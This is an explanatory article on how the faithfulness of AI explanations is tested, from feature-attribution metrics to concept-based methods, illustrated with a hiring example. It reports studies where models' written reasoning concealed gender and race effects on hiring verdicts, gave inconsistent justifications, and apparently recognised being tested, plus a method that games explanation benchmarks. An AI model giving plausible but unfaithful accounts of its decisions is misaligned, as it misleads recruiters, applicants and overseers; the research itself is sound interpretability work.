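# Measuring the faithfulness and usefulness of concept-based and natural-language explanations of AI models

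## Three forms of explanation, and what it means for one to be faithful

An explanation of an AI model is an account, in a form people can read, of why the model produced an output or what some part of the model does. Such accounts are needed because engineers design the training process that sets the numbers inside a neural network, and the network can work without anyone understanding the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that as networks grew during the 2010s, researchers began to ask why a model had made a particular decision. The usual answer was a feature attribution, which gives each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a table column) a number for its importance to one output. Researchers developed most tests of an explanation's accuracy for feature attributions, but many explanations are now scores for human concepts,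 labels for parts of a network, or prose, often written by the model being explained.

The law can require an explanation to be accurate. A US lender that turns down an applicant must send a notice of the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, quote the official interpretation of the rule, under which those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". A notice that gives the wrong reasons fails that standard even if it is well written and satisfies the applicant.

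### One verdict, explained three ways

In *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), models read CV-style personal statements of roughly 300 words and graded each job applicant with labels such as weak, qualified or outstanding. The researchers knew each applicant's gender, race, education and work experience because they had set those values before a language model wrote the statement.

In a simplified example with two grades, qualified and not qualified, an invented applicant named Clara writes that she ran deliveries for a supermarket chain for eight years, has a diploma in logistics, and captains a women's rowing club. The model gives a probability of 0.62 that she is qualified. Changing only the name to a man's and the club to a men's rowing club lowers the probability to 0.46, which changes the verdict to not qualified. Changing only the eight years to one lowers it to 0.21,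 and removing only the diploma lowers it to 0.55.

| Form | Explanation of the verdict on Clara |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "eight years" 0.29, "deliveries" 0.08, "diploma" 0.06, "women's" 0.03, "Clara" 0.02 |
| Concept-based explanation | work experience 0.41, gender 0.16, education 0.07 |
| Free-text explanation | "Clara is qualified because she has eight years of directly relevant experience, backed by a diploma in the field." |

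The figures are made up, but the role they give gender is plausible. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews work on large language models as recruiters and concludes that scoring in favour of women is widespread, though it also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the male-leaning language of job advertisements.

Different facts about the model would make each row false. The word scores apply only to one particular string of words, and even there their meaning is unclear. Shanklin and colleagues point out that such scores could be read as predictions of how much the output changes when each word is altered, as a ranking of the words, or as a way to select a set of top-scoring words. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that accuracy can be measured only for a definite claim. Under the first reading, the low scores for "women's" and "Clara" may be correct,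 since deleting either word leaves the other to signal gender, but nobody would guess from them that gender decided the case.

Concept scores avoid this trouble because they apply wherever the concept appears in the text, whether it is stated or only implied. The 0.16 for gender is the claim that changing the applicant's gender, while holding fixed everything that gender does not cause, moves the output by 0.16. Researchers call that quantity a causal concept effect. Some methods give only scores on an arbitrary scale, where only the order can be right or wrong. Someone also has to think of a concept before its effect can be measured. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model propose the candidates, and found effects of Spanish fluency and of formal writing that earlier hand-picked lists had not covered.

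*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) defines free-text explanations as justifications that are not limited to the words of the input. In one of its examples, a sentence about a race dog on a track conflicts with a sentence about the same dog running around its yard, and the explanation is that people do not usually have a race track in their yard. Highlighting words in the input could not supply that fact. However, it is not obvious what would make a free-text explanation false. The sentence about Clara is true if it means that experience and the diploma were among the reasons, but false if it means that they were the only reasons, which is almost certainly how a recruiter will read it.

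### One decision or the whole model, outputs or insides

All three rows are local explanations, because they concern one decision. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, and it can differ from a local one without either being wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 CVs paired with job descriptions. In five of the models, gender changed the acceptance rate by between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points, always in favour of women, and the models' written reasoning mostly left this out. With a net effect of that size, it can be true that gender affects the model even if it changed the decision on very few of the CVs.

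A "global" explanation is also relative to the inputs someone tested. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models simple hiring prompts with an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. When they added a real company's name and its published description of its culture, three commercial models of the time favoured Black applicants over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, and telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Gender bias followed the same pattern, generally with smaller effects. A global explanation based on the simple prompts would have been accurate for those prompts but wrong for the prompts a recruiter would use.

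Other explanations concern the inside of the network and make no direct claim about any verdict. A network processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for anything inside the network that has a single number as its value on each input, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of activations. Karvonen and Marks obtained a gender direction by averaging a model's activations separately over texts about women ($r_w$) and texts about men ($r_m$), then rescaling the difference $r_w - r_m$ into a direction $u$. For an activation $v$ from Clara's statement, the value of this unit is the dot product $v \cdot u$, which is how far $v$ lies along $u$.

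Probes and sparse autoencoders are two common tools for finding units. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the applicant's gender, from activations. Its success shows that the information is present, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that learns to represent each activation with a few features from a very large set, 16 million in one built for GPT-4. People or language models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

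Suppose one such feature is labelled "women's sport". Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a label as a claim about which inputs raise the unit's value and which do not. By that standard, the label could be perfect even if the unit played no part in the verdict on Clara. Most labels describe only what activates a component, but Sharkey and colleagues think a full description would also cover the effects of its activation.

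The last basic tool, the counterfactual, works from outside the network. It is a changed version of an input, such as Clara's statement with a man's name, which researchers feed to the model to see whether the output changes. The measured effect depends on how the input is edited. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender in some runs by swapping pronouns, and in others by changing a first name ("Neil" to "Neila") or adding a phrase such as "male Director". Across several such versions, the estimated effect for Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points.

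### Faithful, plausible, useful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew on earlier work to define two qualities of an explanation. A faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", while a plausible one is convincing to people. They criticized many researchers for conflating the two, and gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

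They also argued that faithfulness should be measured by degree, not treated as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses some information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Measures of degree would show the tasks and inputs for which an explanation is faithful enough to use.

"Reasoning process" is a loose phrase for what happens in a network. Two months later, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and restated it as an accurate attribution of causality to the model. This version is easier to apply to Clara, where we can ask whether the things named in the explanation caused the verdict. When a model writes its reasoning before it answers, as a chain of thought, we can also require the answer to depend on that reasoning. *The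 Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates explanatory faithfulness, where the text reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, where the answer must also depend on the text. A self-explanation written after the verdict cannot be causally faithful, though it may still describe the decision correctly.

An explanation's usefulness is how much it improves the performance of a person or another AI system on a stated task. For a recruiter, the task might be to catch the model's mistakes.

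The sentence about Clara is plausible but, as a recruiter would naturally read it, unfaithful. Real models also write such sentences. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning in a setting where the model interviewed Black and female candidates at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. For 63 CVs, changing only the demographic signal flipped the decision, and the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender. Some of the 63 may have been borderline cases that any small edit would have flipped, but those would flip in both directions and so cannot explain a ten-point gap in one direction. Arcuschin and colleagues show that such reasoning can seem sincere and sensible until it is compared with the reasoning for a similar case. When a model judged two loan applications that differed in one sentence about religion, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable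 concern in rejecting one and as outweighed by good credit in approving the other.

Faithful explanations can be implausible. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The explanation "It is a fish because there are fingers" sounds wrong, but it may accurately describe a flaw in the model. Faithful explanations can also be useless. A printout of every calculation behind Clara's 0.62 would be fully accurate, but no recruiter could use it.

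An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. In the hiring case, a recruiter would soon learn to distrust verdicts with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a user's performance is no evidence of faithfulness.

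Sharkey and colleagues view usefulness more favorably, and list success at engineering tasks among the ways to test an explanation. The disagreement is mostly about which task to use. A recruiter deciding whether to trust a model's verdict can benefit from anything that correlates with the model being right. An engineer who uses an explanation to choose a change inside the network, and predicts beforehand what the change will do, is much less likely to succeed by accident.

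### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can test plausibility by comparing a model's explanations with large sets of human ones. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks, the great majority produced by human annotators, and one dataset covers about 569,000 pairs of sentences. Such a comparison shows whether a model's explanation resembles what a person would have given, but not what led the model to its answer. Siegel and colleagues note that a correct answer may have several equally good justifications, and that the model may have relied on none of them, only on some accidental pattern in its training data.

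Expert judges do not solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that judges who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need the explanations.

Developers can print out every number in the network, but they lack a translation from those numbers into terms like "experience" or "gender", and any translation they come up with is another explanation that needs testing. The exceptions are artificial networks for which researchers know the true explanation in advance, because they set the weights of a tiny network by hand or compiled a simple program into them. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using such networks to check explanation methods, but warn that what works on toy models may not work on real ones.

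For any other model, the evidence is indirect. Researchers derive a prediction from the explanation and check whether it comes true. For example, if 0.16 is the right score for gender, a man's version of Clara's statement should score about 0.46. Toker and colleagues can compute such an effect exactly in their benchmark, because they control the process that generates each text and can regenerate it with one concept changed. The effect describes only how the output responds, and two models could respond identically while working quite differently inside. The same researchers acknowledge that the true mechanism is inaccessible in practice.

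Text about the inside of a network has no such fixed point. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe another model's activations in prose. Some descriptions indicated that the second model believed it was being tested, although it had not written this. Nobody can observe that belief directly, so the researchers checked whether such descriptions appeared when expected. They appeared more often for test transcripts than for real users' conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This pattern would be expected if the descriptions were faithful, but also if the describing model were reacting to traces of artificial-looking text in the activations, whether or not the other model had concluded anything from them.

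## Tests built for feature attributions, and the assumptions they rest on

If a feature attribution correctly identifies the words or pixels that drove an output, removing them should change that output. Most tests of faithfulness check this prediction. They differ in what they remove and in which change counts as success, and these choices can determine which explanation scores best.

### Removing the important parts

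Researchers used to grade image explanations by whether the highlighted pixels fell on the right object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that a model might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and an explanation that correctly highlighted the road would then lose marks. They proposed two tests that need no human judgement. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's probability for its original answer. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. If $p$ is that probability and $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels out of $n$, the two scores are roughly

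$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(x\text{ without }S_k),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(\text{blurred }x\text{ with }S_k\text{ restored}).$$

The deletion and insertion scores are the areas under two curves. A good explanation should have a low deletion score, because the probability drops early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early. An explanation that does well on one may not do well on the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused maps do better on deletion, while maps that spread importance more widely do better on insertion.

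For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a widely used pair of tests. They apply to rationales, which are snippets of the input offered as support for the output. If $m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class given the full text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\text{ without }r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the rationale should weaken the prediction. The rationale alone should preserve the prediction, so sufficiency should be low, despite its name.

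The model gives Daniel, another invented job applicant, a 0.90 probability of being qualified. The explanation highlights "twelve years" and "depot manager". The probability falls to 0.40 without those words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the explanation does well on both.

When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues form a rationale from the top-scoring words, keeping as many as human annotators highlighted on average in the same dataset. They also average results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The figures mean little by themselves because some models lose confidence more easily than others, so the researchers also report results for random word scores. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to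 altered texts, and 0.058 for random scores.

These tests use an attribution's numbers only to choose or order the parts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treated the numbers as forecasts. Let $\phi$ be the list of scores, $f$ the model's output and $I$ a random change to the input. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the forecast change in output and the actual one:

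$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose Daniel's explanation gives "twelve years" a score of 0.30 and "depot manager" a score of 0.15. Together, these scores predict that removing both phrases will lower the output by 0.45. If the output actually falls by 0.50, the squared error for this change is 0.0025. Infidelity is the average of such errors over many changes to the input.

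The researcher's choice of which changes to test largely determines which attribution method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes $I$. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the gradient, which is the output's rate of change with respect to each feature, has the lowest infidelity. If the changes remove random groups of features with certain weights, the attribution with the lowest infidelity corresponds to Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the others.

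### What removal does to the input

A person would not write Daniel's statement with its key words missing, and the model probably saw nothing like it in training. The score might have dropped to 0.40 because the evidence was gone, or only because the text was broken.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged images were unlike those it was trained on.

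Removal can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that if the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain background, a classifier may label the image a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion, they fill the gaps with a constant value because a good classifier can often infer what belongs in a small blurred patch.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to retrain the network, in a test they called ROAR (remove and retrain). They score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top-scoring fraction $t$ with the average colour, and train a new network $f_t$ on the altered training images. The result is the new network's accuracy on the altered test images,

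$$\text{ROAR}(t)=\Pr\big[f_t(x\text{ without its top fraction }t)=y\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. A larger fall in accuracy means a better attribution. In a check on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, the researchers deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, as if the ranking had been a good one. With retraining, it held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. On real photographs, three widely used attribution methods did no better than random scores.

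Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network ROAR retrains is not the network whose outputs the attribution explains. If two features carry the same information, as Clara's name and her women's rowing club do, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

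Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report a more damaging result in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring an attribution map before the test cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions. This is probably because a blurred map removes solid patches rather than scattered pixels. When the researchers removed a random half of the pixels in each bird photograph, retrained accuracy stayed at 71%, but it fell to 28% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. An attribution map can therefore score well on ROAR because of the shape of the regions it removes.

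Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a different account of the problem with unnatural inputs. They argue that replacing the features clearly causes the drop in a given trained model's confidence, but that people mistakenly take the drop to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random initial weights. In their example, a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher tests it by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The model's output for the mask is the same whatever the word was, and nothing in the training data taught the model what that output should be.

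Several softer forms of removal make the altered input less strange. A researcher can average the output over plausible substitutes for a word, or leave the text intact and block the model's attention to the word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, erase each word only partly. A word enters the network as a vector $x_i$, and they multiply it, entry by entry, by a random mask of zeros and ones:

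$$x_i'=x_i\odot e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(q),$$

with $q=1-a_i$ for comprehensiveness and $q=a_i$ for sufficiency, where $a_i$ is the word's score. In the comprehensiveness test, a word with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its entries and a word with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. This also uses all the scores, whereas hard removal treats two attributions alike if they choose the same top words. The soft version gave real attributions better marks than random ones in 53% of comparisons, against 39% for ordinary comprehensiveness, which is an improvement but not an impressive success rate.

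Hase and colleagues compared several kinds of replacement and found that some produced less unnatural inputs than others, but that training the model on incomplete texts helped much more. They added to each training batch a second copy of every text, with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This taught the model to handle such texts but lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. People who can't train the model they want to explain can only use the replacements that produce less unnatural inputs.

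The weakness also makes the tests easy to cheat. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) inflates scores by detecting whether a text has missing words and changing the output only in those cases. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one attribution method from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

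### Randomizing the model instead

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, left the input alone and altered the model. Their model randomization test compares the attribution $E(x;\theta)$ for a network with trained weights $\theta$ to the attribution for the same network with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so an explanation of the trained one should look very different. The researchers measured the similarity

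$$\rho\big(E(x;\theta),\,E(x;\theta_{\text{random}})\big)$$

with rank correlation and other measures, and a high value counts as failure. In one version they randomized the layers cumulatively from the output downwards, and in another they randomized one layer at a time.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Some other methods were harder to judge because a bird was still recognisable in their maps after several layers of randomization, although the signed scores no longer correlated with the originals.

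Whether a method passes the randomization test can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a clearly different map for a network with random weights, so it passed. The test can only rule methods out, because an attribution that changes with the weights may still misrepresent them.

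### Why the tests disagree

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example of two faithfulness metrics disagreeing. A model classified the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive, and four attribution methods scored its words. LIME ranked last of the four on sufficiency but first on a test that counts how many top-scoring words must be deleted to change the classification.

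Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of such conflicts. They break a test into three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ the assessment of the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ the rule for combining the assessments. They rewrote eight published tests in this form. The table applies the scheme to the tests described above.

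| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Score falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Score stays high | Single comparison |
| Deletion | Input without its top-ranked parts, at many sizes | Score is low | Average |
| Insertion | Blurred input with top-ranked parts restored, at many sizes | Score is high | Average |
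| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Change matches the forecast | Average |

A small change to any column alters what the test checks. For example, one of the eight tests resembles infidelity but combines results by correlation. An attribution whose scores were all ten times too large would score very badly on infidelity but could still achieve a perfect correlation.

Shanklin and colleagues then prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. In their example, a model scores 20 when all four features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. But the features interact, so the first two alone score only 1, while the last two alone score 6. They compare three attributions, using each one's top two features to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

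| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A exactly matches the change in score from removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features alone keep only 1 of the 20 points, which gives it the worst sufficiency. B has better sufficiency than C but worse comprehensiveness. The model's behavior isn't strange, since adding a feature never lowers the score, and dividing the scores by 20 turns them into ordinary probabilities.

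The tests check different claims, so more careful measurement would not settle their disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the explanation's use must determine which test to choose. A notice refusing credit, for example, explains why the lender did not approve the application, so they favour comparing the applicant with someone near the passing mark rather than with an ideal customer. They analyse only feature attributions and selected rationales, so the tests can conflict even on the explanations they were designed for. They exclude ROAR because it changes the model.

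### Four assumptions

For an explanation in another form, there is an earlier problem. All the removal tests take some or all of the following for granted:

1. The explanation's parts are parts of the input.
2. Each part has a score, or at least a rank.
3. The parts can be removed separately.
4. The claim being tested is fixed in advance.

The definitions behind these tests assume that an explanation consists of pieces of the input. Adebayo and colleagues define an explanation as a map with the same shape as the input, and Yeh and colleagues define it as importance scores for the input's features. Some concepts fit these definitions fairly well. For example, a researcher can find the words in a CV that mention a diploma. But formal writing, which affected hiring models in experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, is present in every sentence of a CV, so deleting all the text that carries it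 would delete the whole CV.

Free-text explanations are even harder to test this way. Suppose a model rejects an applicant and explains, "He has no leadership experience." The explanation cites something missing from the input, so there are no words to delete. A sensible check would be to add a sentence about leading a team and see whether the verdict changes. The insertion test can't do this because it only restores pieces of the original. Someone would also have to choose what kind of leadership to describe, such as captaining a rowing club or managing forty drivers.

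Deletion tests are also hard to apply when an explanation relies on information outside the input. If the explanation of Clara's verdict is that delivery work involves planning routes, deleting "deliveries" tests whether the model used the word, but not whether it used the fact about routes, which is stored in its weights if anywhere. Similarly, "her experience is stronger than most applicants'" compares Clara with people who do not appear in her statement. If the model read several applications together, a researcher could remove the others, but if it read only Clara's, there are no others to remove.

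Concept scores mostly satisfy the assumption about scores and ranks, but free text usually does not. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts ten faithfulness tests into four that use the values of the scores and six that use only their order. One can derive the order from the values, but not the reverse. The sentence about Clara, "eight years of directly relevant experience, backed by a diploma", perhaps implies that experience matters more, but it provides no numbers. Using the order of mention as a ranking would be arbitrary, since a writer may put the strongest reason last.

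Removing features one at a time is a doubtful test even for feature attributions. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan model in which a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor alone would help the applicant more than correcting either listed one, because it would remove the whole joint effect of 4.

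Concepts are also causally connected. If Clara had never earned her diploma, she might have had a different job. A causal concept effect includes such consequences, but deleting the word "diploma" does not change the job, so even a perfect deletion measures a different quantity. A free-text reason may also be a relation between facts, for example that the diploma is relevant to the deliveries. Removing either fact also removes the relation, so the test cannot show whether the diploma, the deliveries or the relation between them mattered.

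A causal concept effect, such as the 0.16 for gender, expresses a claim fixed in advance. A deletion test would still check something else, because removing all signs of gender from a text does not turn it into a text about a man. Free-text explanations are more ambiguous than lists of words. The sentence about Clara could mean that the verdict depended on the stated reasons, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those reasons were enough, which sufficiency tests. Neither test checks the stronger reading that nothing else mattered. Her experience and diploma together can score high on comprehensiveness even though gender also decided the case, because a large drop when the stated reasons are removed gives a high score whatever the explanation leaves out.

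### Which tests still run

Infidelity, deletion and insertion curves, and ROAR cannot be run on free text that lacks numbers or a ranking. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency also don't work for reasons that refer to something absent from the input, to background knowledge, or to other applicants. DeYoung and colleagues avoided these difficulties by using only highlighted snippets, even though two of their seven datasets came with free-text explanations by human annotators.

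Some of these tests can be extended to written explanations, but only with a rule that links each explanation to parts of the input. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), for example, extends sufficiency and comprehensiveness to written explanations from models that handle images and text. The result of such a test depends on both the rule and the explanation. If the rule links the sentence about Clara to "eight years" and "diploma", a good result confirms that those words matter. But "Clara is unqualified despite her eight years and her diploma" would get an equally good result because it refers to the same words, even though it gets the verdict backwards.

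Researchers can apply ROAR to a concept if they can remove it from every training and test example. A fall in accuracy after retraining would show that the concept helps predict the correct labels in that data, but not that the original model relied on it, let alone for a particular applicant.

The randomization test is the easiest to carry over, and Adebayo and colleagues describe their approach as applying to any explanation method. It is most useful when a second model writes the explanation. If randomizing the first model leaves the text unchanged, the text was not describing that model. The test is nearly worthless for self-explanations. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so its explanation changes completely and the original passes the test even if it was false. The test also needs a measure of similarity, which is awkward for prose because "gender affected the verdict"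 and "gender did not affect the verdict" share almost all their words.

Infidelity adapts well to concept scores if the changes are to concepts rather than words. For example, checking Clara's gender score against a man's version of her statement measures infidelity with a single change. This fairly tests the effect the score assigns to the concept, and it uses a text that a person could have written, but producing that text becomes the difficult part.

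## Removing a concept from a model's internal state

Rewriting Clara's statement as a man's changes the concept of gender before the model reads the text. Researchers can instead give the model the original statement and change the concept in its activations. They then don't have to write a new text, and the method also works for concepts such as formality, which can't be deleted from a text. The method requires access to the network's internals and a way to locate the concept there.

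### Finding a concept's direction

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) use examples to locate a concept. To find "striped" in an image classifier, they collect photos of striped things and random photos, record one layer's activations for both sets, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Thirty photos of a concept were sometimes enough to train the linear classifier. The concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

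Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), then checks whether a class such as "zebra" responds to this direction. Let $h_k(a)$ be the network's score for class $k$ as a function of the activation $a$. The sensitivity of image $x$ is the rate at which that score rises as the activation moves towards "striped", and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which the sensitivity is positive:

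$$S(x)=\nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v,\qquad \text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If moving the model's internal state towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of each effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photo scores 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones, and compares the result with the average for random images.

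A classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of photos, so even a random "concept" produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photos each time. They keep the concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5 in a two-sided t-test. At one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. With 500 runs, though, even an average quite close to 0.5 can pass, so the test removes meaningless vectors but doesn't show that the remaining concepts matter much.

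The researchers also built a test in which the right answer was approximately known. They put captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on data with a different rate of wrong captions. A network that stays accurate when the captions are removed must be relying on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched this evidence. Fifty people used heat maps of pixel importance to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

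TCAV needs examples of each concept. Automatic methods start from the activations instead, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main ones solve versions of one problem. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the activations for many images, the task is to find two smaller matrices such that

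$$A\approx UV^\top.$$

Each column of $V$ is a concept's direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept one image contains. K-means clustering allows only one concept per image, while principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) forbids negative numbers, so each activation is a sum of parts. A sparse autoencoder limits how many concepts are active at once. People have to label the directions afterwards.

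### Deleting concepts in order of importance

Once an activation is a sum of concepts, the deletion test for pixels carries over almost unchanged. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, run it in these steps:

1. Score each of the $r$ concepts for importance. They use Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept.
2. Set the most important concept to zero in $U$ for every image.
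3. Multiply by $V^\top$ to get new activations, run the rest of the network on them, and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the top two concepts, then the top three, until none is left.

If $\text{Acc}_k$ is the accuracy after removing $k$ concepts, the concept deletion score is

$$\text{C-Del}=\frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{k=1}^{r}(\text{Acc}_0-\text{Acc}_k).$$

If removing three concepts in turn lowers accuracy from 1.00 to 0.40, 0.20 and then 0.10, the score is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90)/4 = 0.575. If an explanation ranked the same concepts in reverse order, accuracy might fall to 0.95, 0.80 and then 0.10, for a score of about 0.29. Concept insertion (C-Ins) starts with every concept at zero, restores them in order of importance, and takes the area under the accuracy curve. Higher is better for both scores. Some papers, including *Decompose the model* (2024), instead report the area under the deletion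 curve, for which lower is better.

Earlier NMF methods choose $U$ and $V$ only to reproduce the activations, and Bhusal and colleagues found that this can change the model's answers before anyone deletes a concept. They took photos of trains that the image classifier ResNet-34 had labelled correctly every time. When they replaced the activations with the reconstruction from *CRAFT* (2022), an NMF method, the classifier got only 40% right. A small error in the activations can be a large error in the output if it lies in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. FACE therefore adds a penalty for changed predictions:

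$$\min_{U,V\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UV^\top\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(A)\,\Vert\,p(UV^\top)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the network's predicted probabilities, KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The table gives results for ResNet-34 with 25 concepts per class, on everyday objects (ImageNet and COCO) and faces (CelebA). ICE is another NMF method.

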